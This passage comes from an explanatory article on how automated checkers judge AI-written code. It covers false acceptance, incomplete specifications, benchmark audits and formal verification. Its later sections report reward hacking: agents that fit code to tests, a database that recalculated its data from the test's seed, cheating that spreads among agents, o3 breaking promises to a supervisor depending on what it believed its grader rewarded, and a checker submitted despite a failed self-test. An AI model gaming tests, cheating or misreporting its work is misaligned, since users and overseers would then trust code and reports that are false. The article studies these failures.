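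SolidCoder separates authority, because it accepts or rejects a program based on the results of running tests. It separates error only partly, because the same model writes the program, the properties and the tests. In the folding example, the model might require that the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder, equals the dividend. For -7/2, C's quotient of -3 and remainder of -1 satisfy this (-3 × 2 - 1 = -7), but so do Python's -4 and 1 (-4 × 2 + 1 = -7). The wrong program would therefore pass the test, because it does have the required property.

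### Whether stronger models can check themselves

One objection is that only weaker models have these problems. Stechly and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 judged its own answers poorly, but this is weak evidence about models that reason at length. Training can also improve self-checking directly. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models to judge their own solutions. The models became much more accurate at judging both their own solutions and another model's, while training only on solving problems did little to improve judging.

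Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, provide evidence on both sides from 37 models on nine sets of problems. They searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Newer models therefore seem to check their work while solving a problem, although such phrases don't prove that they do.

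Yet asking these newer models to check their finished answers brought almost no further gain. This would be expected if they had already corrected the errors they could recognise. For example, if a model makes 20 mistakes and notices 12 while working, a second check by the same model has to find the eight it already missed. Self-checking can therefore make a model much better at the task but still leave it a poor judge of its finished answers.

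Lu and colleagues also found that models with higher accuracy were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Verification across families brought the largest gains. This seems to conflict with Gorbett and colleagues' finding that pairing different families hardly reduces shared errors, but in that study both models judged fixed claims that neither had written. A model checking its own solution judges an answer that its own reasoning has already produced.

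The comparison between families is still confounded by model strength. A strong model checking other families' answers will often be checking weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier to spot and whose scores have more room to rise. When it checks its own answers, the only mistakes left are on problems it finds hard. A cleaner experiment would take one model's wrong answers, have that model and several equally accurate ones judge them, and compare their false acceptance rates.

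Running code instead of imagining the result still helped on the contest problems with two stronger models, whose reasoning had been improved by reinforcement learning. SolidCoder raised Grok-4.1-Fast from CodeSIM's 95.2% to 98.2% and GPT-OSS-120B from 87.9% to 92.1%. On the easier HumanEval problems, where CodeSIM already solved about 98% with either model, SolidCoder brought no improvement.

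## When the checker's specification is incomplete

Running a program shows what it does, but a checker also needs a specification of what it should do, and specifications have gaps. The folding function that the counterexample-guided search accepted is correct for every pair of operands its specification covers. But it still crashes the compiler on a legal C program that contains this line and never runs the division:

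`if (debug) x = 1 / 0;`

The specification excluded zero divisors because C defines no quotient for them. That justifies not requiring a particular number, but the function still has to handle the case, and it should leave the expression unfolded. The verifier searched only the operands that the specification covers, so it could never return a zero divisor as a counterexample. It accepted the function, and the loop ended without feedback.

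### Four causes of wrong verdicts

By the user's standard, a checker's verdict can be wrong for at least four reasons:

| Cause | Example from constant folding | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A missing requirement | Nothing covers a zero divisor | A person or document that supplies the requirement |
| A wrong requirement | The expected value of -7/2 is -4 | An independent source, such as GCC |
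| Too few tests | The rule is right, but every test uses positive operands | More varied tests |
| An error in something the checker trusts | The test script counts a crash as a pass | Tests of the checker itself |

Random testing quickly finds a division that rounds the wrong way, but ten million random tests will miss a division-by-zero crash if the test generator follows the specification and never produces a zero divisor. A wrong requirement can do more harm than a missing one, because the checker then rejects correct code and its feedback leads the code generator to make the same mistake.

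Errors in the checking software can affect a whole test collection at once. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, screened the existing checkers for 267 agent tasks and discarded 45 tasks with confirmed defects. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They discarded 35 of those 37 because Terminal-Bench's software counted skipped tests as passes.

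### The precision ceiling

Even a small false acceptance rate limits what a loop can gain from extra attempts. Iyengar derived an exact formula for this limit. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The checker accepts a correct attempt with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Write a for the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s for the probability that the checker accepts it at all:

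`a = tp`

`s = a + f(1 − p)`

The loop stops at the first accepted attempt. It delivers a correct answer on attempt k if the checker rejects the first k − 1 attempts and the next one is correct and accepted. The probability of this is a(1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding these probabilities for attempts 1 to N gives a geometric series, whose sum is:

`success after N attempts = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)`

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the chance that the loop accepts any answer within N attempts, and it approaches 1 as N grows. More attempts can therefore raise the success rate only as far as a/s, the precision ceiling.

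The table shows success with a checker that accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. The last column shows success on the same hard task with a perfect checker.

| Attempts allowed | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.05, perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 89% | 19% | 23% |
| 20 | 91% | 33% | 64% |
| No limit | 91% | 34% | 100% |

On the hard task, 20 attempts end with a correct answer 33% of the time and a wrong one 63% of the time. The same checker looks reliable on the easier task only because most of the answers it checks there are correct or get replaced by correct ones.

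The odds that an accepted answer is correct are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f, so halving the false acceptance rate doubles those odds. For the ceiling on the hard task to reach 90%, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.6%.

False rejections are less serious if the loop can keep trying. A checker that rejects every wrong answer and half of all correct ones still allows a success rate of up to 100%. But with only one attempt, a false rejection means the task fails. In Iyengar's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects, an agent with one attempt per task solved 32.5% of tasks when every attempt was submitted, but 25.1% when an attempt was submitted only if a language-model checker approved it.

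The formula applies to one task at a time, so using it with an average success rate across tasks can give misleading results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on problems from the MATH collection. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems tested.

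The formula also describes resampling, in which p stays fixed. Feedback can raise the ceiling for the next attempt by making that attempt more likely to be correct, but only on requirements that the checker tests.

### Resampling with weak tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much an incomplete checker can limit accuracy. The models they tested wrote short Python functions for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple programming tasks. The original tests served as the checker, and the much larger test suites HumanEval+ and MBPP+ stood in for the user's real standard.

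Among answers that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For some of these models, accepted answers were correct less often than GPT-4o's single, unchecked attempts. Such a model can't match that accuracy by trying again, because more attempts don't change the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Many of the accepted errors were ordinary oversights. One function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Another function sorted number words such as "three" and "nine" but dropped duplicates.

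Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to delivering a wrong answer. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct answer, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computation. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

This is surprising at first, because each attempt is independent of the last. The reason is that a rejection is evidence that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrated this with a model of two kinds of task, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and the model solves them 87% of the time. It solves the rest 13% of the time. The checker accepts every correct answer and a quarter of wrong ones. These values imply the following chances for each attempt, given that the checker rejected all the earlier ones:

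| Attempt | Task is easy | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts.

Errors rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The models they tested are now old, and people wrote all the tests that served as the checker.

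### Better models can have more convincing errors

The false acceptance rate, which is the chance that a wrong answer passes, is easy to confuse with the chance that a passing answer is wrong. As models improve, the two can move in opposite directions.

Stroebl and colleagues found that an answer that passes the checker is less likely to be wrong if it comes from a better model. Iyengar reanalysed the same programs and found that when a better model does give a wrong answer, that answer is more likely to pass. On HumanEval, the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that pass, rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because better models give far fewer wrong answers. The table combines Iyengar's rates with invented solve rates of 10% and 88%.

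| Out of 1,000 attempts | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100 | 880 |
| Wrong answers | 900 | 120 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 14 | 37 |
| Share of passing answers that are wrong | 12% | 4% |

A weak model's mistakes often break a function outright, so almost any test catches them. A strong model's remaining mistakes are probably concentrated in the cases that short test suites leave out.

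A user deciding whether to trust an accepted program needs the figure in the last row, which improves with the model. But someone maintaining the tests needs the false acceptance rate, because tests that caught nearly every mistake of last year's model may miss a third of this year's. Iyengar found a similar effect with reward models, which give each answer a score, but adjusting the passing score for each generator removed it. A pass/fail test has no passing score to adjust, so the only remedy is better tests.

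### Bugs in formally verified systems

Proof removes the problem of too few tests, since it covers every input the specification allows. The other three causes remain. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several machines. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 bugs over more than eight months of code review and testing.

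None of the bugs was in the distributed protocols, which are hard to implement and a common source of bugs in unverified systems. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and disk. For example, Verdi's shim layer assumed that one read from a network connection would return a client's whole request, so a partial request crashed the server. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the program used a protocol that can deliver a packet twice, so a repeated packet could overwrite new data with old.

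Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make an incorrect program appear to pass. The last two bugs were in specifications. In Chapar, an assertion in an example client program repeated the condition that led to it, so it was always true. IronFleet's servers discard duplicate requests so that a resent request isn't carried out twice, but the specification omitted this feature. Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification, even though an application that relied on the feature could then fail. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include the feature.

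This experiment suggests a general way to look for missing requirements, called negative testing. A tool breaks part of the program, and if the verifier still accepts it, the specification doesn't cover that part. Fonseca and colleagues automated this for IronFleet as part of a toolkit that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. But negative testing can reveal only missing requirements that the program already meets. The folding function has no code for zero divisors that a tool could break, so negative testing wouldn't reveal that the specification omits them.

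Antithesis, a software-testing company, draws a similar lesson from Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Starting from a formal specification prevents a huge number of bugs, but Raft's specification covers only the core of the protocol, so the surrounding code depends on its programmers' assumptions.

### Audits of coding benchmarks

Tests in coding benchmarks more often make the opposite error and reject correct programs. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a problem description and the project's code, and hidden tests check its change to the code. To select the benchmark's problems, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and 500 remained.

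OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4%:

- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%)** required a particular implementation. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so solutions that named the function differently failed.
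- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%)** checked for behaviour the description never requested. In one case the original code change had fixed three separate issues. The description mentioned one, but the tests covered all three.
- **Other faults** affected 5.1%.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which models tended to fail. That still means at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, had serious faults.

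Faulty tests can also reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced it around version 4.1.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a human making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Both covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so there may be more. The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little of the requested feature,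 which let incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the problem engineers cited most often, while the agent review found it in 4.1%.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Now that language models can write proofs easily, more of the difficulty lies in stating what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that a checked proof doesn't settle whether the formal model matches the real program or whether the theorem expresses what the user wanted. They write for Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, so they have a commercial interest in the argument, but they cite several independent results.

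One example comes from SysMoBench, a benchmark in which language models describe real software in TLA+, a formal language for system designs. Claude was asked to describe one product's version of Raft and returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with the product. Leading models' specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

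Another example shows how a proof can be valid but useless. Researchers gave a model the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45) to translate into the proof assistant Lean. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Because the theorem's assumption can never hold, the false conclusion is provable.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into formal models by fixed rules instead of having a language model interpret it. Anthropic's proofs about compiled libraries partly avoid the problem this way, because their specifications came automatically from existing tests, but those specifications omit whatever the tests don't cover.

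People also write faulty specifications. Earlier researchers found that 10% of the expert-written specifications in one collection for the Dafny verifier were wrong. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

One test checks whether a specification is too weak. Suppose a function returns the larger of a and b, but its specification requires only that the result be at least a. The function passes verification. The verifier then takes an arbitrary value that satisfies the specification and tries to prove that it equals the function's output. With a = 3 and b = 5, the function returns 5, but 4 also satisfies the specification, so the proof fails, showing that the specification is too weak.

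A specification that passes this test can still be wrong. One that requires division to round down exactly matches a program that uses `//`, even if rounding down is wrong. The test would also miss the zero-divisor crash, because it compares the program with the specification only on inputs that the specification allows. And it would fail a specification that deliberately leaves a choice open, such as one that lets a search return any matching item. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a step that translates the specification back into ordinary language for the user to confirm.

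### Writing tests from a list of rules

The most direct remedy for a missing requirement is to write it down. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measured how much this improves AI-written tests. One model wrote a small Python function from a short request that left out some edge cases. A second model wrote tests, and the first used any failures to repair its code. In one condition, the second model saw the request and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. In the other, it also saw the full specification as a list of rules and wrote one test for each. The final code was evaluated with hidden tests written by hand.

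On the eight main tasks, 30 of 48 first drafts had bugs.

| What the tester received | Buggy drafts caught | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 0 of 30 | 38% |
| Request only, twice as many tests | 3 of 30 | 42% |
| Request and instruction to test edge cases | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Request and list of rules | 30 of 30 | 100% |

The content of the rules mattered much more than the list format, since the tester caught 27 of the 30 bugs when it received the same specification as a paragraph. The benefit persisted with stronger models. With functions written by Claude Opus 4.8, the rules raised the share of correct programs by 38 percentage points over the edge-case instruction, even though the edge-case condition had an extra round of repair. On four new tasks, success rates were lower, at 61% with the rules and 25% without.

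Without the rules, the tester sometimes invented requirements. For example, the request for a function that formats durations left out the rule that zero units should be omitted. The tester expected "1h 0m 0s" instead of "1h", and its feedback pushed the repairs toward the wrong format. On three other tasks, tests written without the rules rejected correct code in 33% of checks, compared with none for tests written from the rules.

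These results also show that the method depends heavily on the list of rules. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught only 6 of 30 bugs. The remaining tests were all accurate, so their results gave no sign that anything was missing. When they instead added a wrong rule that treated the buggy behaviour as correct, the tests still caught all 30 bugs because the correct rule was also on the list. However, 15 of the 87 tests now checked for the wrong result.

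As in Ray and Goyal's text-adventure games, the feedback passed on facts that the first model had never received. Putting the rules in the original request might have prevented many of the bugs.

### Checkers written by AI

A model could also write the whole checker from the task description. Yin and colleagues tested 19 models on this, using 222 tasks that passed their screening. The tasks covered tool calls, changes to a simulated environment and code repairs. They gave each model the information an agent doing the task would have, and the model wrote a program that returned only "pass" or "fail". They then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden cases, including unusual but valid solutions.

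The checkers rejected 79.2–96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1–70.2% of valid ones. The best checker overall, from GPT-6 Astra, rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepted 67.4% of valid ones.

A loop would do well if every task had these last two rates. If half of all attempts were correct, its precision ceiling would be 93%, and extra attempts would make up for the false rejections. But the errors were concentrated in particular tasks. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88–96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution the researchers tried. Extra attempts don't help with such a checker, and its feedback can only be misleading.

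In one task, an agent had to handle a customer who wanted to close a credit card. The list of permitted tools in GPT-6 Astra's checker left out a harmless query about the customer's past disputes. All nine hidden valid solutions used that query, so the checker rejected them. The model had tested its checker on a solution without the query, but even that test returned "fail" because the model had used up its allowance for running the environment. It acknowledged that the test was incomplete and submitted the checker anyway.

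Asking for more reasoning barely changed the overall scores. Yin and colleagues suggest testing a new checker first on a solution known to be correct and then on other solutions the task permits. The first test needs only one trusted solution and would expose a checker that rejects everything.

### An "unknown" verdict

The credit-card checker could return only "pass" or "fail", even when it couldn't run its check. An "unknown" verdict would have distinguished a failed solution from a check that couldn't run. This verdict would also suit the folding function, because the specification states which operands it excludes. The checker could report that division by zero is outside the specification and request input on what the compiler should do.

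On the hard task from the table of ceilings, p is 0.05 and the checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. Suppose it could also return "unknown", and did so for four-fifths of the wrong answers it used to accept and a fifth of the correct ones. This would lower t to 0.8 and f to 0.02, raising the precision ceiling from 34% to 68%. A person would have to review the roughly 9% of attempts marked "unknown", or the loop would have to discard them.

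Haeri and Ghelichi's results suggest that good tests can help decide which programs to hold back. They ranked programs by the share of tests each one passed, then measured the error rate among accepted programs as a user accepts more of the ranking, starting from the top. The error rate averaged 0.257 with tests written from the rules and 0.577 with tests written from the request alone. Even a perfect ranking would score about 0.26 if 30 of 48 programs are wrong, as in the main experiment, because the average includes the point where the user accepts every program.

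But if the rules omit a requirement, a program that violates it can still pass every test and come top in a ranking of this kind. The checker can reliably report "unknown" only for gaps it can detect, such as an excluded input, a check that didn't run or a proof that timed out.

### Asking the user

Only the user can supply requirements that exist only in their head. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, studied about 200 bugs from each of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. More than 80% were visible in a plain-language description of what the program did. Of those, 43.6–46.7% arose because the request was underspecified and the model made a plausible but wrong choice. A benchmark would count these as execution failures, but the model had no correct understanding to act on. Some of the apparent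 gap between understanding and execution may therefore come from incomplete requests.

Their method, Verifiable Literate Programming, lets users review a program without reading code:

1. A language model writes a Python program from the user's request.
2. Mostly fixed rules translate the program into structured English. A model supplies the wording only for parts that rules handle badly, such as library calls.
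3. A model compares the description with the request and asks the user about likely mismatches.
4. The user confirms or corrects each highlighted line, and the model revises the program.
5. Automatic tools check the program's use of libraries and any properties the user has confirmed. Failures go back to the model.

Across two models and two benchmarks, the share of correct programs rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%. In most of the evaluation, however, a language model that could see the reference solution played the user. Real users may not know exactly what they want or notice that a description is wrong. Yuan and colleagues also ran a study with eight people, half of whom had little programming experience, on eight tasks that the initial code had failed. The final success rate was between the two models' rates with simulated users, which is encouraging, but the sample was very small.

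The method also takes up the user's time. With GPT-5.4, it generated 9 questions per task on general programming problems and 86 per task on reproducing trading strategies from finance papers. Between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a change in the code, and the rest took the user's effort without improving the program.

It also missed requirements when the request and the program contained no hint of them. One task was to keep a record of deleted files, and the benchmark's tests required a particular Python logging function that wasn't in the request. A model should find a zero divisor more easily, because the description would contain a division and the model could ask what should happen when the divisor is zero. The user would still have to know that a C compiler must accept a program that divides by zero.

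## When passing the check becomes the goal

The folding function's crash on a zero divisor is an accident, because the specification omitted a requirement but nothing in the search favoured programs that crash. An omission does more harm when violating the unstated requirement also raises the score. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to separate ordinary mistakes from reward hacking. An ordinary mistake might be an error that appears only when two operations overlap in time and that the tests happen to miss. A coding agent is reward hacking if it removes the locks that prevent such errors because the program then runs faster and still passes the tests.

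Reward hacking can occur without deception or intent whenever a process favours higher scores, whether that process chooses among finished candidates, guides revisions or trains the model.

### Keeping the best of many candidates

With a pass/fail checker, the precision ceiling fixes the share of accepted answers that are wrong, however many attempts the loop allows. When the checker returns a score instead, that share can rise with the number of attempts. Suppose legitimate rewrites of a program at most double its speed, but one candidate in 200 takes a shortcut that violates an untested requirement and runs six times as fast. If the loop keeps the fastest of N candidates, it delivers the shortcut with probability 1 − 0.995ᴺ, which is 0.5% for one candidate, 22% for 50 and 92% for 500, even though the generator produces shortcuts at the same rate in each case.

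Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the effect of such searches on 30 programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature in isolation, while hidden tests combined the same features. The measure is:

`gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate`

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, yet Anthropic's Claude Code had a gap of 43–48 percentage points under each of three search strategies. More search didn't reliably reduce the gap, and the largest gaps often grew. Keeping the candidate with the best visible score produced the largest gap for OpenAI's Codex but not for a third agent, OpenCode, so selecting this way doesn't always widen the gap.

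Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which probably overstates it. One agent did write a 2,900-line supposed compiler that looked up memorised test inputs instead of compiling them. But a program whose features work separately but fail when combined may simply be unfinished. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is also what we would expect if they lacked the skill to build the whole system.

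### The database that recalculated its data

Feedback informs the generator about the check as well as the fault. The line "expected: -3" shows what C requires, but it also reveals one entry in the checker's table of answers. Krentsel and colleagues point out that every failure, benchmark score and review comment reveals more about what the evaluator rewards.

In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) described a widely retold example of this, in which an agent made a database six times faster but had stopped storing data. A week later, in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) wrote that the agent had abandoned "the requirement to store data".

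*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a system that uses Claude agents to write key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, one store's speed jumped roughly sixfold. A surprised reviewer read the code and found that the agent had noticed that the benchmark computed each value from its key and a small seed. The store saved only the seed and recalculated each value on request, and it passed the tests because every value matched.

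According to Liu and colleagues, the program broke a requirement that nobody had written down. But the example specification in their paper requires a read to return the last value written. The program would break that rule as soon as a user saved something unpredictable, such as a photograph. The predictable test values were therefore at least as much a cause as the missing requirement. Krentsel and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, count both as causes. Liu and colleagues recommend test values that contain hidden randomness and tests that restart the database.

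Withholding detailed feedback can lead agents to write slower programs. In one test, agents that saw only overall speed produced a data store that handled 0.57 million operations per second, compared with 0.93 million for FASTER, an established system. When they also saw measurements such as memory use and disk activity, the figure rose to 2.14 million. An agent needs such details to find out why a program is slow, but it can also use them to fit the program to the benchmark.

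### Cheating that spreads among agents

An agent can also learn about a check from verdicts on other agents' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The problems came from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which one visible test contradicts the task, so every correct program fails that test. The instructions forbade writing special cases for the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Passing the faulty test is therefore strong evidence of cheating.

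When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of accepted and rejected submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. That sentence explains how the check works but gives no help with solving the problem. Single agents given the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

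Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. To find out whether the verdict mattered, Vaid showed agents identical code and changed only the label. In one experiment, 96% copied an accepted cheat, compared with 68% when Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. An AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the visible tests.

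The habit carried over within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% baseline. An honest agent's warning worked much better before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted.

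Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence of contagion than the label experiments, because Vaid didn't randomly assign most agents' neighbours to cheat, and some agents cheated before any neighbour had. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary programming, where agents can usually pass the tests honestly.

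### Training on test results

Choosing among samples leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning on test results, the model attempts many tasks, tests score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly training can make a rare behaviour common. Suppose honest work passes 30% of the time on hard tasks, exploiting a weak test passes 90% of the time, and each round of training multiplies the odds of exploiting the test by the ratio of the second rate to the first, which is three. A model that starts by exploiting the test in 1% of attempts will exploit it in 71% after five rounds. If a better test reduces the exploit's pass rate to 10%, the odds fall by two-thirds each round.

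In real training, it is harder to see what a model has learned, so researchers need a second evaluator. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on contest problems. They used a deliberately leaky evaluator to set the reward and a strict one only to audit the results. If the pass rate rises much faster on the leaky evaluator than on the strict one, the model is learning to exploit the leaky evaluator.

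A model may also learn something more general than one exploit, namely to do whatever it expects its grader to reward. Such a model behaves just like an obedient one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their grader:

1. They made two copies of a model and trained both on thousands of invented documents.
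2. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.
3. Both copies then faced a task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although they needed it to finish the work.

The difference in how often the two copies broke the promise shows how much their behaviour depended on the grader's supposed preference. To test the method, the researchers used preferences about coding style and models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but it was less reliable for a model trained to please users.

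Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also used neutral preferences, such as a preference for single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some others.

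o3 is an old model, and these versions lacked the safety training of a released product. There is related evidence from a newer one. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that steering the model against this representation lowered its reward in training.

### Differences between models

Pressure to pass doesn't lead every model to cheat at the same rate. In one experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats that agents could see in the record and measured how often three OpenAI models cheated:

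| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

After seeing one accepted cheat, the two GPT-5.6 models cheated at rates 38 percentage points apart, so the company that trained a model is a poor predictor of how often it cheats.

The ranking also depends on the experiment. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing one. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the opposite order for two other models, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' exploits far more often than GPT-5.5. A low cheating rate can also mean that a model couldn't carry out the exploit, although that can't explain the low rate of a model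 that identifies the faulty test every time.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, and that GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%.

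### Real skill from the same pressure

Training on measured results can also teach a model to do the task. Bansal (2026), in *Training a 4B model to produce 81% faster query plans than Postgres*, trained a small Qwen model to advise Postgres, a widely used database, on how to carry out queries. Postgres ran each suggestion and compared the time with that of its own default plan. The rewards in Bansal's example match a simple formula:

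`reward = ln(default time / new time)`

Against a baseline of 118 milliseconds, a plan that took 74 scored +0.47 and one that took 163 scored -0.32. The model could change how Postgres found an answer but not the answer itself, so it couldn't gain speed by returning wrong results. It could still have learned plans that suit only the training queries.

Jitskit's results were also mostly real improvements. Its databases beat the best existing system on all 18 specifications, by up to 4.6 times. An auditing agent periodically reads the code for shortcuts and adds tests to block them. In one run, the program relied on the benchmark's keys being consecutive numbers. The auditor added a test with scrambled keys, and the replacement without this shortcut was 17% slower. The audits missed that none of the databases reclaimed the space taken up by old data, which the 30-second performance test was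 too short to require.

Simply telling an agent that withheld tests exist may help. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu describes having an agent spend a month speeding up a program that searches text for patterns. The agent fitted the program closely to the public benchmark until Luu warned it about a second, hidden one. It then generalised its optimisations enough to do tolerably well on both. This is one anecdote without a control, but the warning took little effort.

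A broader specification can remove a shortcut. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program with a machine-checked proof that decompressing a file always restores the original. AI agents repeatedly sped it up, and each change had to keep the proof valid. In one benchmark, it compressed files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust program, though other libraries were faster than both. Such a proof covers every possible file, so an agent can't pass by recalculating predictable test data.

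The proof doesn't cover speed, however, and pressure can shift to whatever the specification leaves open. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) examined GenDB-V, an agent-built database with formal verification and reported speedups of 22 to 61 times over leading systems. One of those systems, Umbra, ran the benchmark's queries in about 540 milliseconds, and just reading the data from memory would take about 280. A 22-fold speedup therefore requires skipping most of the work. GenDB-V did this by preparing data structures in advance for the benchmark's own queries. In another mode, its agents wrote facts about how the benchmark numbers its records into the code. Because the code checks whether those facts hold, it can be overfitted to the benchmark and still be proven correct.

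### What a higher pass rate shows

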